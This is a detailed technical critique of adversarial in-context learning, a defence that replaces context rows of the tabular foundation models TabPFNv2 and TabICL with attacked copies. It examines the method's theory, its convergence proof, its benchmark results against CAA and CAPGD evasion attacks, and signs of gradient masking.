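The first feature averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.2 and −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The second feature predicts better on clean data because its class averages lie two standard deviations from zero. It is also easier to attack, because shifting it by 0.3 is enough to move an average row of either class past zero.

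The clean weights are Σ⁻¹μ = (1, 20). Their clean accuracy is Φ(5/√5) = Φ(2.24), or 98.7%. Under attack it becomes

Φ( (5 − 0.3 × 20.02) / √5 ) ≈ Φ(−0.45) ≈ 32.6%

Solving the equation for τ gives about 0.2975, and the robust weights are about (0.77, 0.65). Clean accuracy falls to Φ(1.16), or 87.8%, and robust accuracy rises to Φ(0.77), or 78.0%.

The defender can also add less noise than τ, or more:

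| Variance of added noise | Weight of feature 2 relative to feature 1 | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 98.7 | 32.6 |
| 0.01 | 10.1 | 98.3 | 49.3 |
| 0.05 | 3.5 | 94.6 | 71.7 |
| 0.10 | 2.0 | 91.5 | 76.3 |
| 0.2975 | 0.84 | 87.8 | 78.0 |
| 1.00 | 0.40 | 86.0 | 77.5 |

A variance of 0.05 achieves most of the gain in robust accuracy with less than half of the loss in clean accuracy, so a defender who cares about both might stop well short of the optimum. Adding too much noise does little further harm here, which helps because a defender would rarely know τ exactly.

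These figures all assume unlimited rows. With 100 rows, the estimated centre of the second feature has a standard error of 0.01 on clean data and about 0.055 after adding noise of variance 0.2975. The larger error is more than a quarter of the centre's true value of 0.2. Using several noisy copies of each clean row would reduce the extra error.

The example doesn't contradict Kumano's theorem that standard pretraining can't produce the best robust rule. The theorem covers only clean context rows from the same family of tasks as in pretraining, and the example uses noisy rows.

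A learner given noisy rows finds the best rule for queries with the same random noise. If the data are two Gaussian clouds with equal covariance and the noise has the right variance, this is also the best rule against a worst-case move of length b. For other data, the best rule for random noise can differ from the best rule against a worst-case move.

### Why a pretrained network may fail on the noisy rows

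The idealised learner computes Σ̂ from scratch for any context. A pretrained network only needs to give the same answers on contexts like those used in pretraining, and in Kumano's setting these all have the same μ and Σ apart from a rotation.

A single-layer network with standard pretraining uses only the average of y_i x_i. Noise leaves this average unchanged, so a noisy context has no effect on its rule. With two layers, the result can be much worse. Write m for the average of y_i x_i and M for the average of x_i x_iᵀ. For the two features above, one two-layer linear transformer with optimal clean accuracy uses query weights proportional to

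205m − 100Mm

On clean rows, m = μ and M = Σ + μμᵀ, so the formula gives (205, 41) − (204, 21) = (1, 20), the best clean rule. On the noisy rows, M increases by τI, so the formula subtracts a further 29.7μ and gives about (−28.7, 14.1). The weight on the first feature now has the wrong sign, and clean accuracy drops to 18.4%, far worse than guessing. Other networks with the same clean answers could respond differently to the noise, but standard pretraining on these tasks does not favour the ones that respond well.

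The proof that h is optimal suggests another way to change the rows. The defender can move each context row of class y by −yτh, towards the other class, and keep its true label. The class centre becomes Σh and the covariance is still Σ, so the idealised learner again returns the best robust rule, Σ⁻¹Σh = h. The table compares the two learners, with clean accuracy first and robust accuracy second.

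| Context rows | Idealised learner (%) | Two-layer network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.7 / 32.6 | 98.7 / 32.6 |
| Noise of variance τ added | 87.8 / 78.0 | 18.4 / 10.8 |
| Moved towards the other class | 87.8 / 78.0 | 84.3 / 76.0 |

The moved rows bring performance close to the optimum in the same network where the noisy rows ruined it. Two contexts that are equally good for the idealised learner can therefore have opposite effects on a particular frozen network. A defender has to test a context on the model it will be used with.

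The moved rows are attacked copies with true labels, the kind of context that adversarial in-context learning (AICL) uses. They work here because the move is the worst attack on the robust rule. If the defender instead computed the worst attack on the original rule, with weights (1, 20), almost all of the move would be along the second feature, shifting its centre from 0.2 to about −0.1. The idealised learner would then give that feature a negative weight, and the learner's clean accuracy would fall to 23.6%. Using an attack on the undefended model can therefore overcorrect, because the right attack depends on the rule that the finished context will produce.

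For linear transformers, it is easy to show that a robust context exists. The two-layer network reaches the exact optimum if every context row equals its label times (0.76, 0.64), which is the robust direction scaled to length 1. A one-layer network predicts with the weights Γᵀm, where m is the average of the context rows, so if Γ is invertible, the defender can obtain any weights h by choosing rows that average to (Γᵀ)⁻¹h. Anwar and colleagues used the same freedom to hijack single predictions.

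This result is weaker than it sounds, because the defender must already know h to build these rows and could then use h to classify queries without the network. Context tuning is useful only if the defender can find good rows without first solving the task some other way. Adding noise comes closer to meeting this condition, since the defender only has to choose a variance, but it depends on the network responding to noisy rows as the idealised learner does.

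No comparable theorem covers TabPFN or TabICL. Their pretraining uses synthetic tables with many different structures, so they may adapt to an unusual context better than a network that has seen only one covariance. But the best robust rule for a real table is rarely linear, and domain constraints let an attacker change some features but not others. The frozen weights may be unable to produce such a robust rule from any context, and the Gaussian results can't exclude that.

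## Replacing context rows with attacked copies

No theorem shows whether a robust context exists for TabPFN or TabICL, so a defender has to search for one. Djilani and colleagues do this with a defence called adversarial in-context learning (AICL), which replaces some of the context rows with attacked copies that keep their correct labels. They compare it with adversarial fine-tuning (AFT).

### The two objectives

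Both defences try to lower the model's average loss on queries under the worst permitted attack. AFT adjusts the weights θ and keeps the context fixed. AICL adjusts Δ, a table of limited changes to the features of the context rows, and keeps the weights and the labels fixed.

In AFT, the defender shuffles the labelled rows and divides them into several splits. One split serves as the queries and the others as their context. The defender attacks the query rows, then takes a gradient step on the model's weights to lower the loss on the attacked rows. An epoch ends once every split has served as the queries. The defender reshuffles the rows before the next epoch so that the weights don't adapt to one particular context. The finished model uses the new weights with the original rows as its context.

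AICL uses the same splits, attacks and reshuffling as AFT, but it puts the attacked rows back into the context instead of updating the weights.

### Ten rows in five splits

Suppose the context has ten rows. Before the first epoch, the defender fixes a mask, the list of rows that the procedure may change. Here the mask covers rows 1 to 5. The symbol 3′ stands for the attacked copy of row 3.

| Step | Held-out split | Row attacked | Context during the attack |
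|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 8 | 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10 |
| 2 | 1, 6 | 1 | 2, 3′, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| 3 | 5, 10 | 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, with 1′ and 3′ in place of 1 and 3 |
| 4 | 2, 9 | 2 | 1′, 3′, 4, 5′, 6, 7, 8, 10 |
| 5 | 4, 7 | 4 | 1′, 2′, 3′, 5′, 6, 8, 9, 10 |

In step 1, the defender removes rows 3 and 8 from the context and treats row 3 as a query. The attack searches for a small change to row 3 that makes the model mislabel it, with the other eight rows as context. The defender then replaces row 3 with the changed copy, 3′, keeping row 3's true label, and puts row 8 back unchanged. By step 5, the attack runs against a context in which half the rows are already attacked copies.

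Row 3 is held out of the context while it is attacked because the model could otherwise copy the answer from an almost identical labelled row, which a genuine query would rarely have.

After the first epoch, the context contains the attacked copies 1′ to 5′ and the original rows 6 to 10. The defender then reshuffles, and row 2 might now share a split with row 7. The next attack on row 2 starts from the clean row 2, not from 2′, and its result replaces 2′. Djilani and colleagues therefore keep a clean version of the table alongside the changing one and split both in the same way.

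Starting each attack from the clean row keeps every copy within the defence radius ε of its original. If each attack started from the previous copy and could move it by another ε, a row could drift by 20 × 0.3 = 6 over 20 epochs, and its label might no longer be correct. With the clean start, extra epochs recompute the changes against a newer context but don't enlarge them.

The experiments use five splits and up to 20 epochs. Djilani and colleagues build the defence with ε = 0.3 and then test it against attacks with a larger radius of 0.5. They make one version with CAPGD, the gradient attack, and another with CAA, which adds a genetic search. They list an optimiser and a learning rate for both AFT and AICL, although AICL as they describe it has no weights to update.

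They do not report what share of the rows the mask covers, or how they choose those rows. This is a serious omission, because a context with 5% attacked rows is a very different defence from one with 95%. The class balance of the masked rows also matters. If most were positive, their copies would place positive labels among the negative rows and could push the model towards answering "positive" in general. This would raise recall under attack, the study's measure of robustness, even if the model had not learned to resist attacks.

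### A maximisation without a minimisation

In AFT, the attack raises the loss on the held-out rows, and the gradient step then lowers it. AICL has the attack but no step that lowers the loss. Its objective is to find replacements that reduce the robust loss of future queries, but the procedure picks a replacement that increases the loss of the row itself and does not check the effect on other queries. Djilani and colleagues call AICL a heuristic, in contrast to the gradient-based AFT.

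The two aims can conflict. Take the one-layer linear transformer with Γ equal to the identity matrix, so that f(x) = mᵀx, where m is the average of y_i x_i over the context. Suppose the two classes have centres μ and −μ with ‖μ‖ = 1, and that there are many rows. Against an attacker with budget b, the average score of the correct class is

μᵀm − b‖m‖

With clean rows, m = μ, so for b = 0.5 the score is 0.5. The worst attack on a context row moves it straight towards the other class. If every row moves by 0.3, m shrinks to 0.7μ and the score falls to 0.35. Moving the rows in the opposite direction would raise it to 0.65. Neither change alters any decision, because m keeps its direction, so in this network AICL makes the model less confident but no more robust.

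For other learners the same procedure can work very well. Consider again the idealised learner that estimates the class centre and the covariance Σ from its context and returns the weights Σ⁻¹μ. Suppose its current weights are w, and every context row of class y has moved by −yεw/‖w‖, which is the worst attack on w. The estimated centre is then μ − εw/‖w‖. The weights stop changing when

Σ⁻¹(μ − εw/‖w‖) = w

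which rearranges to

(Σ + (ε/‖w‖) I) w = μ

This is the equation for the best robust rule, with τ = ε/‖w‖. So if the copies ever stop changing, the learner is optimally protected against an attacker with the same budget as the defender.

Whether they settle depends on the order of the replacements. The table uses the earlier two-feature example, with μ = (1, 0.2), Σ = diag(1, 0.01) and ε = b = 0.3. It assumes unlimited rows, all covered by the mask.

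| Context | Weight of feature 2 relative to feature 1 | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean rows | 20 | 98.7 | 32.6 |
| All rows replaced at once | −10 | 23.6 | 0.2 |
| All rows replaced at once, second epoch | 51 | 98.4 | 21.4 |
| Five splits in turn, one epoch | 0.88 | 87.9 | 78.0 |
| Best robust rule | 0.84 | 87.8 | 78.0 |

Replacing every row at once overshoots the optimal weights, and the next epoch overshoots in the other direction. Replacing the rows one split at a time, over five splits, avoids this. After the first few replacements, the learner relies less on the fragile second feature, so later attacks put less of their budget into it. Copies that have moved in different directions also add variance, as random noise would. The weights are close to optimal after one epoch, but further epochs keep shifting them because a small change in the context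 near the optimum still redirects the next attack.

A pretrained network may resemble the idealised learner, the one-layer transformer or neither, and only experiments can show how TabPFN and TabICL respond.

### Reasons to expect a benefit

Djilani and colleagues argue mainly by analogy with adversarial training. Both procedures give the model a mixture of clean and attacked rows, use an attack in place of the inner maximisation, and keep refreshing the attacked rows as the model changes. They add that tabular foundation models depend more on their context than on their weights on a new task, so the context should be the better place to intervene. The analogy omits gradient descent on the loss, which is the step that makes adversarial training work.

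They also suggest that attacked copies make the context look more like the queries that the attacker will send. This is plausible for a model that behaves like a vote among similar rows. An unpaid loan that an applicant has disguised as a good one would land near the attacked copies of other unpaid loans, which carry the correct label and could outvote the good loans around them. But an unaltered good loan in the same region could be misclassified for the same reason, so the benefit depends on how many unaltered queries fall there. It also depends on the attacker moving the query in roughly the directions that the copies cover.

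A more technical argument is based on gradients. The model compares queries with context rows through shared attention and embedding layers, so the gradients of the loss with respect to each are linked. From this, Djilani and colleagues infer that a change that raises the loss on queries gives, "after sign flip in the replacement", a direction that lowers it for context rows. But the algorithm inserts the attacked copy as it is, without flipping any sign. In the one-layer example, the score is 0.65 or 0.35 depending on whether the sign is flipped.

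They report one piece of direct evidence, which is that the actual replacements have a positive average cosine similarity with the direction that reduces robust loss fastest. This means that, on average, the replacements point at least partly in that direction. They don't give the value or name the models or datasets, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is. Even when the directions agree, the loss is only guaranteed to fall if the step is small enough, and a replacement can move a row by the full 0.3.

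### What the convergence theorem assumes

Djilani and colleagues support the method with a proof that AICL converges. Let X′(t) be the context after t replacements, and let F(X′) be the average loss on held-out rows under the worst permitted attack. The theorem states that

‖X′(t+1) − X′(t)‖ → 0 and ‖∇F(X′(t))‖ → 0

The context stops changing at a point where no small change to it would alter the robust loss to first order. The proof requires five assumptions.

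| | Assumption | Does it hold for AICL? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Changes to the context stay within fixed bounds | Yes, because attacks start from clean rows |
| A2 | Held-out rows and future queries come from the same distribution | Plausible for random splits |
| A3 | The gradient of the robust loss changes smoothly | Not always |
| A4 | Each replacement lowers the robust loss on average | Unproven |
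| A5 | The steps shrink over time at a set rate | Not in the algorithm as written |

A4 is the crux. If r is the change that a replacement makes to its row, A4 requires, for some constant α₀ > 0,

E[ F(after) − F(before) ] ≤ −α₀ ‖r‖²

This is the claim that a sceptic would want to see proved, namely that inserting a row chosen to fool the model makes the model harder to fool. Once it is granted, half of the theorem follows in a line. The loss starts at F(X′(0)) and can't fall below zero, so adding up the decreases gives

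α₀ Σ E‖r‖² ≤ F(X′(0))

The sum of the squared changes is finite, and the changes must therefore shrink to zero.

The other half is harder to prove. A procedure that leaves every row unchanged satisfies A4, since both sides of the inequality are zero, but the gradient of the robust loss need not be zero. To rule this out, the proof would need a further condition that the replacements stay large as long as the gradient is large, which none of the five assumptions guarantees.

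Djilani and colleagues acknowledge that A3 may fail, since they sometimes found TabPFNv2 numerically unstable. They accept that the guarantee would then cover only the regions where the gradient is well behaved. The worst-case loss can also lack a well-defined gradient at some points, even if the network is perfectly smooth, because it is a maximum over many possible attacks and can have a kink where two of them are equally damaging.

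The theorem also describes a somewhat different procedure from the one in the experiments. In the proof, each update moves a row one step from its current position, and the steps get smaller as t grows. The algorithm instead runs a complete attack from the clean row every time. Djilani and colleagues say that an adaptive attack such as CAPGD implies A5, but CAPGD shrinks its steps only within a single attack and starts the next with a large step again. A row can therefore move as far in epoch 20 as in epoch 1. Moves this large can keep the context from converging, as happens with the idealised learner whose rows all change at once and whose context jumps back and forth.

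Even a valid proof would establish little about security. The gradient can be zero at a poor local minimum, or even at a maximum of the loss. A context can also be stable but useless. In the one-layer transformer, for example, the copies stop changing after one epoch without improving any decision.

### Keeping only the replacements that help

Djilani and colleagues respond to doubts about A4 with an optional check, which their algorithm does not include. The defender measures the robust loss on held-out rows before and after a replacement, and if the loss has not fallen, shrinks the step and tries again. The defender then enforces A4 instead of assuming that the model satisfies it.

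The test would add the missing minimisation, making AICL a search in which the attack generates candidate changes and the held-out loss determines which are kept. A defender who found no useful copies would keep the clean context. The theorem would still need a slightly stricter rule, because A4 requires a decrease proportional to ‖r‖² and the test enforces only some decrease.

The main obstacle is computation, because measuring robust loss requires attacking the held-out rows again for each candidate context. With 10,000 rows, 20 epochs and a mask that covers every row, the defender would have to judge 200,000 single-row replacements. Judging a whole split at a time would reduce this to 100 decisions, but the defender would then accept harmful copies along with useful ones.

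The loss estimate is also only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. If the defender uses a gradient attack, the test will accept changes that merely cause gradient masking. If the defender reuses the same held-out rows for many decisions, the context may overfit to them. A separate set for the final evaluation would reveal this.

### Methods with similar names

Do, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Optimization via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, use almost the same name for a method that has nothing to do with resisting attacks. Their adv-ICL improves the prompts of language models by setting two of them against each other. A generator answers questions, and a discriminator judges whether a question and answer come from real data or from the generator. If D(x, y) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to "real" and G(x) is the generator's answer, the game is over

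J = E[ log D(x, y) ] + E[ log(1 − D(x, G(x))) ]

The discriminator's prompt should make J large and the generator's prompt should make it small. The weights of both models stay fixed. A third language model proposes five rewordings of one instruction or demonstration at a time, and the procedure adopts the best one only if it raises J for the discriminator or lowers J for the generator.

The method aims to improve answers to ordinary questions. It raised ChatGPT's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 71.0% to 74.0%, but nobody perturbs the queries, so the gain is not evidence of robustness. Like AICL, the method improves a frozen model by changing its examples, and it includes the kind of acceptance test that AICL lacks. Its convergence result also has a familiar weakness, because Do and colleagues assume that an optimal prompt exists and that the rewording model can produce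 it.

The word "robust" causes a different confusion in Peroni, Le and Sheinin (2025), in *Robust Tabular Foundation Models*. Their adversary chooses the settings of the program that generates synthetic training tables, such as the share of categorical features, and looks for kinds of table on which TabPFNv2 does badly. A high loss alone would not be a useful target, because the adversary could pick tables that no model can learn. The adversary therefore maximises a gap:

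TabPFN's loss − the lowest loss among baselines such as XGBoost and random forests

Training then updates TabPFN's weights on tables with large gaps. On TabArena, a benchmark of real tables, mean normalised AUC (a ranking score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 on each dataset) rose from 0.903 to 0.930. A model that is robust in this sense performs well across many kinds of dataset, but it may still change its answer when an applicant alters a loan request slightly. *RAD-TFM* chooses generators adversarially in the same way and also aligns the synthetic tables with real datasets from a target domain.

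Kumano's adversarial pretraining is closer in purpose to AICL because it trains on attacked queries, but it changes the weights before the model is given its task. A defender with a frozen model would need a different model to benefit from either kind of pretraining.

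## What replacing rows gains, what it costs and how strong the tests are

Djilani and colleagues tested AICL on the three datasets they had attacked, LCLD, URL and WIDS. They added a fourth, HELOC, where the task is to predict from homeowners' credit histories whether they will pay on time over two years. The table shows recall on the positive class, in percent, with the original context and with one the defender built using CAA. The attacker had a radius of 0.5 and the defender 0.3.

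| Model | Dataset | Original, clean | Original, CAA | AICL, clean | AICL, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | LCLD | 59.7 | 9.0 | 60.4 | 41.2 |
| TabPFNv2 | URL | 97.1 | 25.2 | 96.2 | 69.4 |
| TabPFNv2 | WIDS | 70.7 | 30.8 | 70.7 | 51.5 |
| TabPFNv2 | HELOC | 73.5 | 0.3 | 73.7 | 35.4 |
| TabICL | LCLD | 59.6 | 10.2 | 60.3 | 39.6 |
| TabICL | URL | 96.7 | 20.2 | 97.3 | 75.6 |
| TabICL | WIDS | 75.5 | 30.5 | 76.2 | 54.7 |
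| TabICL | HELOC | 70.9 | 10.9 | 72.5 | 40.8 |

Recall under attack rises by at least 20 points in every row of the table. On URL, the attack lowered the original TabPFNv2's recall by 71.9 points, and the new context restored 44.2 of them, or 61%. Across the table, the share restored ranges from 48% to 72%. The remaining losses are large, with the defended TabPFNv2 missing about 31 of every 100 disguised phishing links, compared with about 75 for the original.

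These figures vary by at most half a point between runs of the attack. But the clean figures don't vary at all, which suggests that each row of the table comes from a single defended context. The small variation therefore reflects randomness in the attack, and the gain could be quite different with another sample of context rows or another choice of which to replace.

*When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* offers some independent support for the idea of defending a frozen model by changing its context. It describes a way to build context rows that resemble queries people have manipulated, and reports better predictions without retraining. Its experiments concern strategic manipulation, so they can't confirm how well AICL resists CAA.

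### Comparison with adversarial fine-tuning

AFT, which updates the weights and leaves the context alone, did far less. The table gives recall under CAA.

| Model | Dataset | Original | AFT using CAPGD | AFT using CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | LCLD | 9.0 | 12.8 | 12.0 |
| TabPFNv2 | URL | 25.2 | 31.8 | 31.2 |
| TabPFNv2 | WIDS | 30.8 | 25.7 | 31.1 |
| TabPFNv2 | HELOC | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
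| TabICL | LCLD | 10.2 | 4.3 | 20.4 |
| TabICL | URL | 20.2 | 16.8 | 22.6 |
| TabICL | WIDS | 30.5 | 14.8 | 32.2 |
| TabICL | HELOC | 10.9 | 0.1 | 7.2 |

The largest gain from AFT is 10.2 points, about half the smallest gain from AICL using CAA. According to the paper's text, AICL outperforms AFT in all cases. But in the paper's tables, when the defender built the context with CAPGD alone, TabPFNv2 scored 25.9 on URL, less than with either version of AFT.

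AFT may have been poorly tuned. Djilani and colleagues used AdamW with an initial learning rate of 1e-6 for up to 20 epochs, and report no other rates. One AdamW step moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate. The algorithm makes one update per split, so if AFT used five splits, as AICL did, it made at most 100 updates and moved each weight by at most about 0.0001 in total. By comparison, Anwar and colleagues used 100,000 steps to make small transformers robust through adversarial training.

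However, the updates were large enough to change the models. AFT using CAPGD lowered TabICL's clean recall on WIDS from 75.5% to 54.6%. Adversarial training should at least protect against the attack used in training, but recall under CAPGD rose only on URL. It was almost unchanged on LCLD and fell on WIDS and HELOC, for example from 49.2% to 34.2% for TabPFNv2 on WIDS.

Djilani and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' reliance on their context. They may be right, but the comparison is weak evidence because the fine-tuning hardly worked. A fair test would tune the learning rate and the number of steps until AFT resisted CAPGD, then compare the two defences under CAA. The comparison matters less for a defender whose model is frozen, since they can't use AFT anyway.

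### Comparison with adversarially trained specialised models

A defender who can choose any model could train a specialised one on attacked inputs. Djilani and colleagues took their specialised models from *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark of adversarial robustness for tabular deep learning that also evaluates models with CAA. Each model had 100 iterations of hyperparameter search. The table gives recall under CAA after adversarial training, with clean recall in brackets.

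| Model | LCLD | URL | WIDS | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 63.0 (70.3) | 52.3 (95.2) | 66.6 (78.0) | 24.5 (90.1) |
| STG | 13.4 (16.7) | 89.8 (94.3) | 45.1 (62.6) | 15.1 (88.8) |
| TabNet | 0 (0) | 91.8 (99.5) | 58.5 (98.4) | 100 (100) |
| TabTransformer | 69.9 (74.5) | 52.9 (93.9) | 65.2 (77.3) | 2.4 (70.3) |
| VIME | 10.2 (65.1) | 67.8 (93.4) | 52.3 (72.1) | 10.2 (74.9) |
| TabPFNv2 with AICL | 41.2 (60.4) | 69.4 (96.2) | 51.5 (70.7) | 35.4 (73.7) |
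| TabICL with AICL | 39.6 (60.3) | 75.6 (97.3) | 54.7 (76.2) | 40.8 (72.5) |

A specialised model leads on LCLD, URL and WIDS. TabNet scored perfectly on HELOC only because it labelled every row positive. Excluding TabNet, both foundation models lead on HELOC.

The paper argues that AICL is more consistent across datasets than adversarial training of specialised models. This is true compared with STG, whose robust accuracy on LCLD is 13.4% in the tables, although the introduction gives it as 81.5%. It isn't true compared with RLN or TabTransformer on the three main datasets, where their lowest scores are 52.3% and 52.9%, compared with 41.2% for TabPFNv2 and 39.6% for TabICL. Only HELOC supports the argument against RLN and TabTransformer, which both do much worse there.

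STG also does well without any defence, scoring 52.6% on LCLD and 63.6% on WIDS, more than either foundation model after AICL. Adversarial training made it worse on both datasets. A lender who cares mainly about evasion might do better with an ordinary STG than with a defended TabPFNv2, although STG's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) on WIDS is lower, 36.3 against 42.5.

### The cost in clean accuracy and computing time

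Djilani and colleagues measured the loss in clean performance on the whole test set, including the negative rows that they did not attack. The table compares each original model with the same model using its CAA-built context. Precision is the share of rows the model labels positive that really are positive.

| Model | Dataset | MCC | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | LCLD | 25.4 → 25.0 | 33.9 → 33.4 | 60.1 → 60.8 |
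| TabPFNv2 | URL | 92.8 → 90.6 | 96.1 → 94.5 | 96.8 → 96.2 |
| TabPFNv2 | WIDS | 43.0 → 42.5 | 35.3 → 34.6 | 70.5 → 70.7 |
| TabPFNv2 | HELOC | 43.5 → 41.1 | 68.0 → 66.1 | 73.4 → 73.7 |
| TabICL | LCLD | 25.5 → 25.4 | 33.9 → 33.8 | 60.5 → 60.6 |
| TabICL | URL | 92.8 → 91.4 | 96.0 → 94.3 | 96.9 → 97.2 |
| TabICL | WIDS | 42.0 → 39.4 | 32.2 → 29.4 | 75.5 → 76.2 |
| TabICL | HELOC | 41.3 → 40.4 | 67.4 → 66.1 | 70.9 → 72.5 |

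MCC falls in every case, by 0.1 to 2.6 points. The paper describes this as little impact, which is fair on LCLD, but the losses elsewhere could matter in practice. Suppose a filter using TabPFNv2 checks 1,000 web addresses, half of them phishing links. The number of legitimate sites it blocks would rise from about 20 to 28. Among 1,000 intensive-care patients, of whom 86 die, TabICL's false alarms would rise from about 137 to 157, while the number of deaths it correctly predicts would rise by less than one.

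The defence also takes much longer to prepare than a clean foundation model, which is ready in seconds. Building a context with CAPGD took about two hours for TabPFNv2 on LCLD and URL and 5.6 hours on WIDS. For TabICL it took about 1.2 hours on LCLD and URL and 2.4 hours on WIDS. AFT took just 0.5% to 4% longer, because both procedures must attack the same rows and the weight update that only AFT performs adds little time.

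These times don't cover contexts built with CAA, which gave the best results. Building those probably takes much longer, because CAA adds the slow MOEVA search. An appendix lists the total for hardening as 24 hours of GPU time, but the reported CAPGD runs alone add up to about 29 hours, so it is unclear how much GPU time the stronger version needs. A lender would also have to decide how often to repeat the hardening, because new loans would enter the context as ordinary clean rows.

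### Why clean accuracy falls so little

In Kumano's theory, the best clean rule and the best robust rule usually differ, so a defender who reaches the robust optimum must give up clean accuracy. The losses here look small beside gains of 20 to 55 points in recall under attack. But the theory also predicts that the first gains are cheap. Let t measure how far a defender has moved the model's rule from the best clean rule towards the best robust rule. For small t,

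clean accuracy ≈ A − a t²

robust accuracy ≈ R + r t

where A and R are the starting values and a and r are positive constants. Clean accuracy is at its peak when t = 0, and a curve is flat near its peak. Robust accuracy isn't at its peak there, so it begins to rise straight away.

The earlier example with two features and a noisy context has this pattern. Adding noise of variance 0.01 raised robust accuracy by 16.7 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4. The last increase before the optimum, from 0.10 to 0.2975, raised robust accuracy by only 1.7 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.7. AICL's small loss of clean performance may therefore mean that it has made only the improvements that barely affect clean performance. The models still lose at least 19 points of recall under attack, so they could be far from the robust optimum.

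The real attacker is also more restricted than Kumano's, who can move a query in any direction. On LCLD, Lending Club controls 19 features that an applicant can't change. A model that relied more on those features could become more robust without losing much accuracy, which may help explain why clean accuracy drops least on LCLD.

A less welcome explanation is that some of the robustness isn't real. If the attack fails to find some damaging rows, the defender hasn't yet made the trade-offs needed to resist them.

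### What recall under attack leaves out

Every robust score in the study is recall, so a model can also raise its score by labelling more rows positive, as TabNet did on HELOC. On LCLD, TabNet instead labelled every row negative and scored 0%. Djilani and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that these scores are not representative. TabNet's clean recall on WIDS rose from 79.7% to 98.4% after adversarial training, which suggests a milder shift towards positive labels, but the researchers report no precision for the specialised models after training.

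The clean figures rule out that explanation for AICL. A model that labelled every web address as phishing would have a precision of 50%, whereas the defended TabPFNv2 has 94.5%. In the example with 1,000 addresses, it labels about 509 as phishing, compared with 504 before the defence. Precision fell in all eight cases and recall rose in seven, which suggests a slight shift in that direction, but the shift is far too small to account for a gain of 44 points.

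A local shift is harder to rule out. The model might have learned to answer "positive" in the region where disguised positive rows tend to fall. If few ordinary rows fall there, clean precision would hardly change. The model would then resist people who disguise phishing links but could be easy to fool into flagging legitimate ones, for instance by someone who wants a competitor's site blocked. Measuring this would require attacks on negative rows, which the study doesn't report.

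Another useful comparison would take almost no effort. The defender could lower the original model's threshold for answering "positive" until its precision matched that of the defended model, then attack it again. Any recall that AICL achieved beyond that of the adjusted model would come from something other than a greater tendency to answer "positive".

### Signs of gradient masking

The results for contexts that the defender built with CAPGD alone are the clearest reason to be cautious about the tests. Each cell shows recall under CAPGD, then recall under CAA.

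| Model | Dataset | Original | AICL using CAPGD | AICL using CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | LCLD | 22.4 / 9.0 | 42.0 / 14.7 | 49.3 / 41.2 |
| TabPFNv2 | URL | 47.6 / 25.2 | 94.7 / 25.9 | 96.1 / 69.4 |
| TabPFNv2 | WIDS | 49.2 / 30.8 | 63.7 / 42.5 | 65.7 / 51.5 |
| TabPFNv2 | HELOC | 5.0 / 0.3 | 67.9 / 7.4 | 73.0 / 35.4 |
| TabICL | LCLD | 18.5 / 10.2 | 47.1 / 20.8 | 51.2 / 39.6 |
| TabICL | URL | 82.9 / 20.2 | 95.8 / 31.0 | 97.0 / 75.6 |
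| TabICL | WIDS | 38.2 / 30.5 | 55.5 / 50.3 | 60.0 / 54.7 |
| TabICL | HELOC | 11.9 / 10.9 | 66.5 / 10.8 | 72.4 / 40.8 |

On URL, the CAPGD-built context raised TabPFNv2's recall under CAPGD from 47.6% to 94.7%, but recall under CAA was 25.9%, practically the same as without a defence. A defender who tested only with gradient attacks would have thought the problem almost solved. On HELOC, CAPGD had no measurable effect on the defended TabICL, whose recall was 66.5% with and without the attack, but CAA reduced it to 10.8%.

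This looks like gradient masking, since a search that ignores gradients still finds the damaging rows. A related explanation is that the context has overfitted to one attack. The attacked copies lie where CAPGD tends to move rows, so a model that votes among similar rows could answer correctly there and remain wrong elsewhere. In either case, an attacker can use a different search.

The result is more encouraging on WIDS, where the same kind of context raised recall under CAA from 30.8% to 42.5% for TabPFNv2 and from 30.5% to 50.3% for TabICL. The defender built these contexts without MOEVA, so they gave some protection against an attack they were not designed for.

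Contexts built with CAA haven't faced a comparable test, because Djilani and colleagues used the same two attacks, CAPGD and MOEVA, both to build the contexts and to test them. On URL and HELOC, CAPGD now accounts for less than 2% of the recall lost under CAA, so the scores depend almost entirely on how well 100 iterations of MOEVA perform. On LCLD and WIDS, CAPGD still accounts for between 26% and 75% of the loss, so the gains on those two datasets are more credible than the larger ones on URL.

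Longer searches did much more damage to both undefended models on URL, but Djilani and colleagues don't report testing the defended models against them. They also don't vary ε for the defended models. The figures of 69.4% and 75.6% on URL are best read as recall against an attacker who stops after 100 iterations.

MOEVA relies on the model's output probabilities, so misleading signals can affect it even though it doesn't use gradients. If the probability of the correct class stays flat until just before the decision changes, the search gets little guidance. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a defence that adds a consistent bias to the scores the attacker can see, so the attacker optimises the wrong objective. AICL isn't designed to do this, but a changed context could have a similar effect by accident.

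### Whether the attacker used the new context

A test of AICL is meaningful only if the attacker works against the finished context. Rows crafted against the old context might fail just because the context has changed. When Djilani and colleagues gave an attacker only a tenth of the true context, TabPFNv2's recall was 46.0% on LCLD and 62.2% on URL, close to its 41.2% and 69.4% with AICL. Replaying old attacks could therefore have produced gains of this size without any improvement in robustness.

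The paper's threat model gives the attacker full access to the context, which implies that the attacks were run afresh against the defended context, but its account of the defence experiments doesn't state this outright. The results for TabICL on HELOC are nearly conclusive. Against the original context, CAPGD lowered recall from 70.9% to 11.9%, and MOEVA lowered it by only one more point. CAPGD's altered rows had no effect against the CAPGD-built context, so if the rows from the original attack had been reused there, only the few that MOEVA had added could have lowered recall, and it should have stayed near 65%. It fell to 10.8%, so MOEVA must have found new rows.

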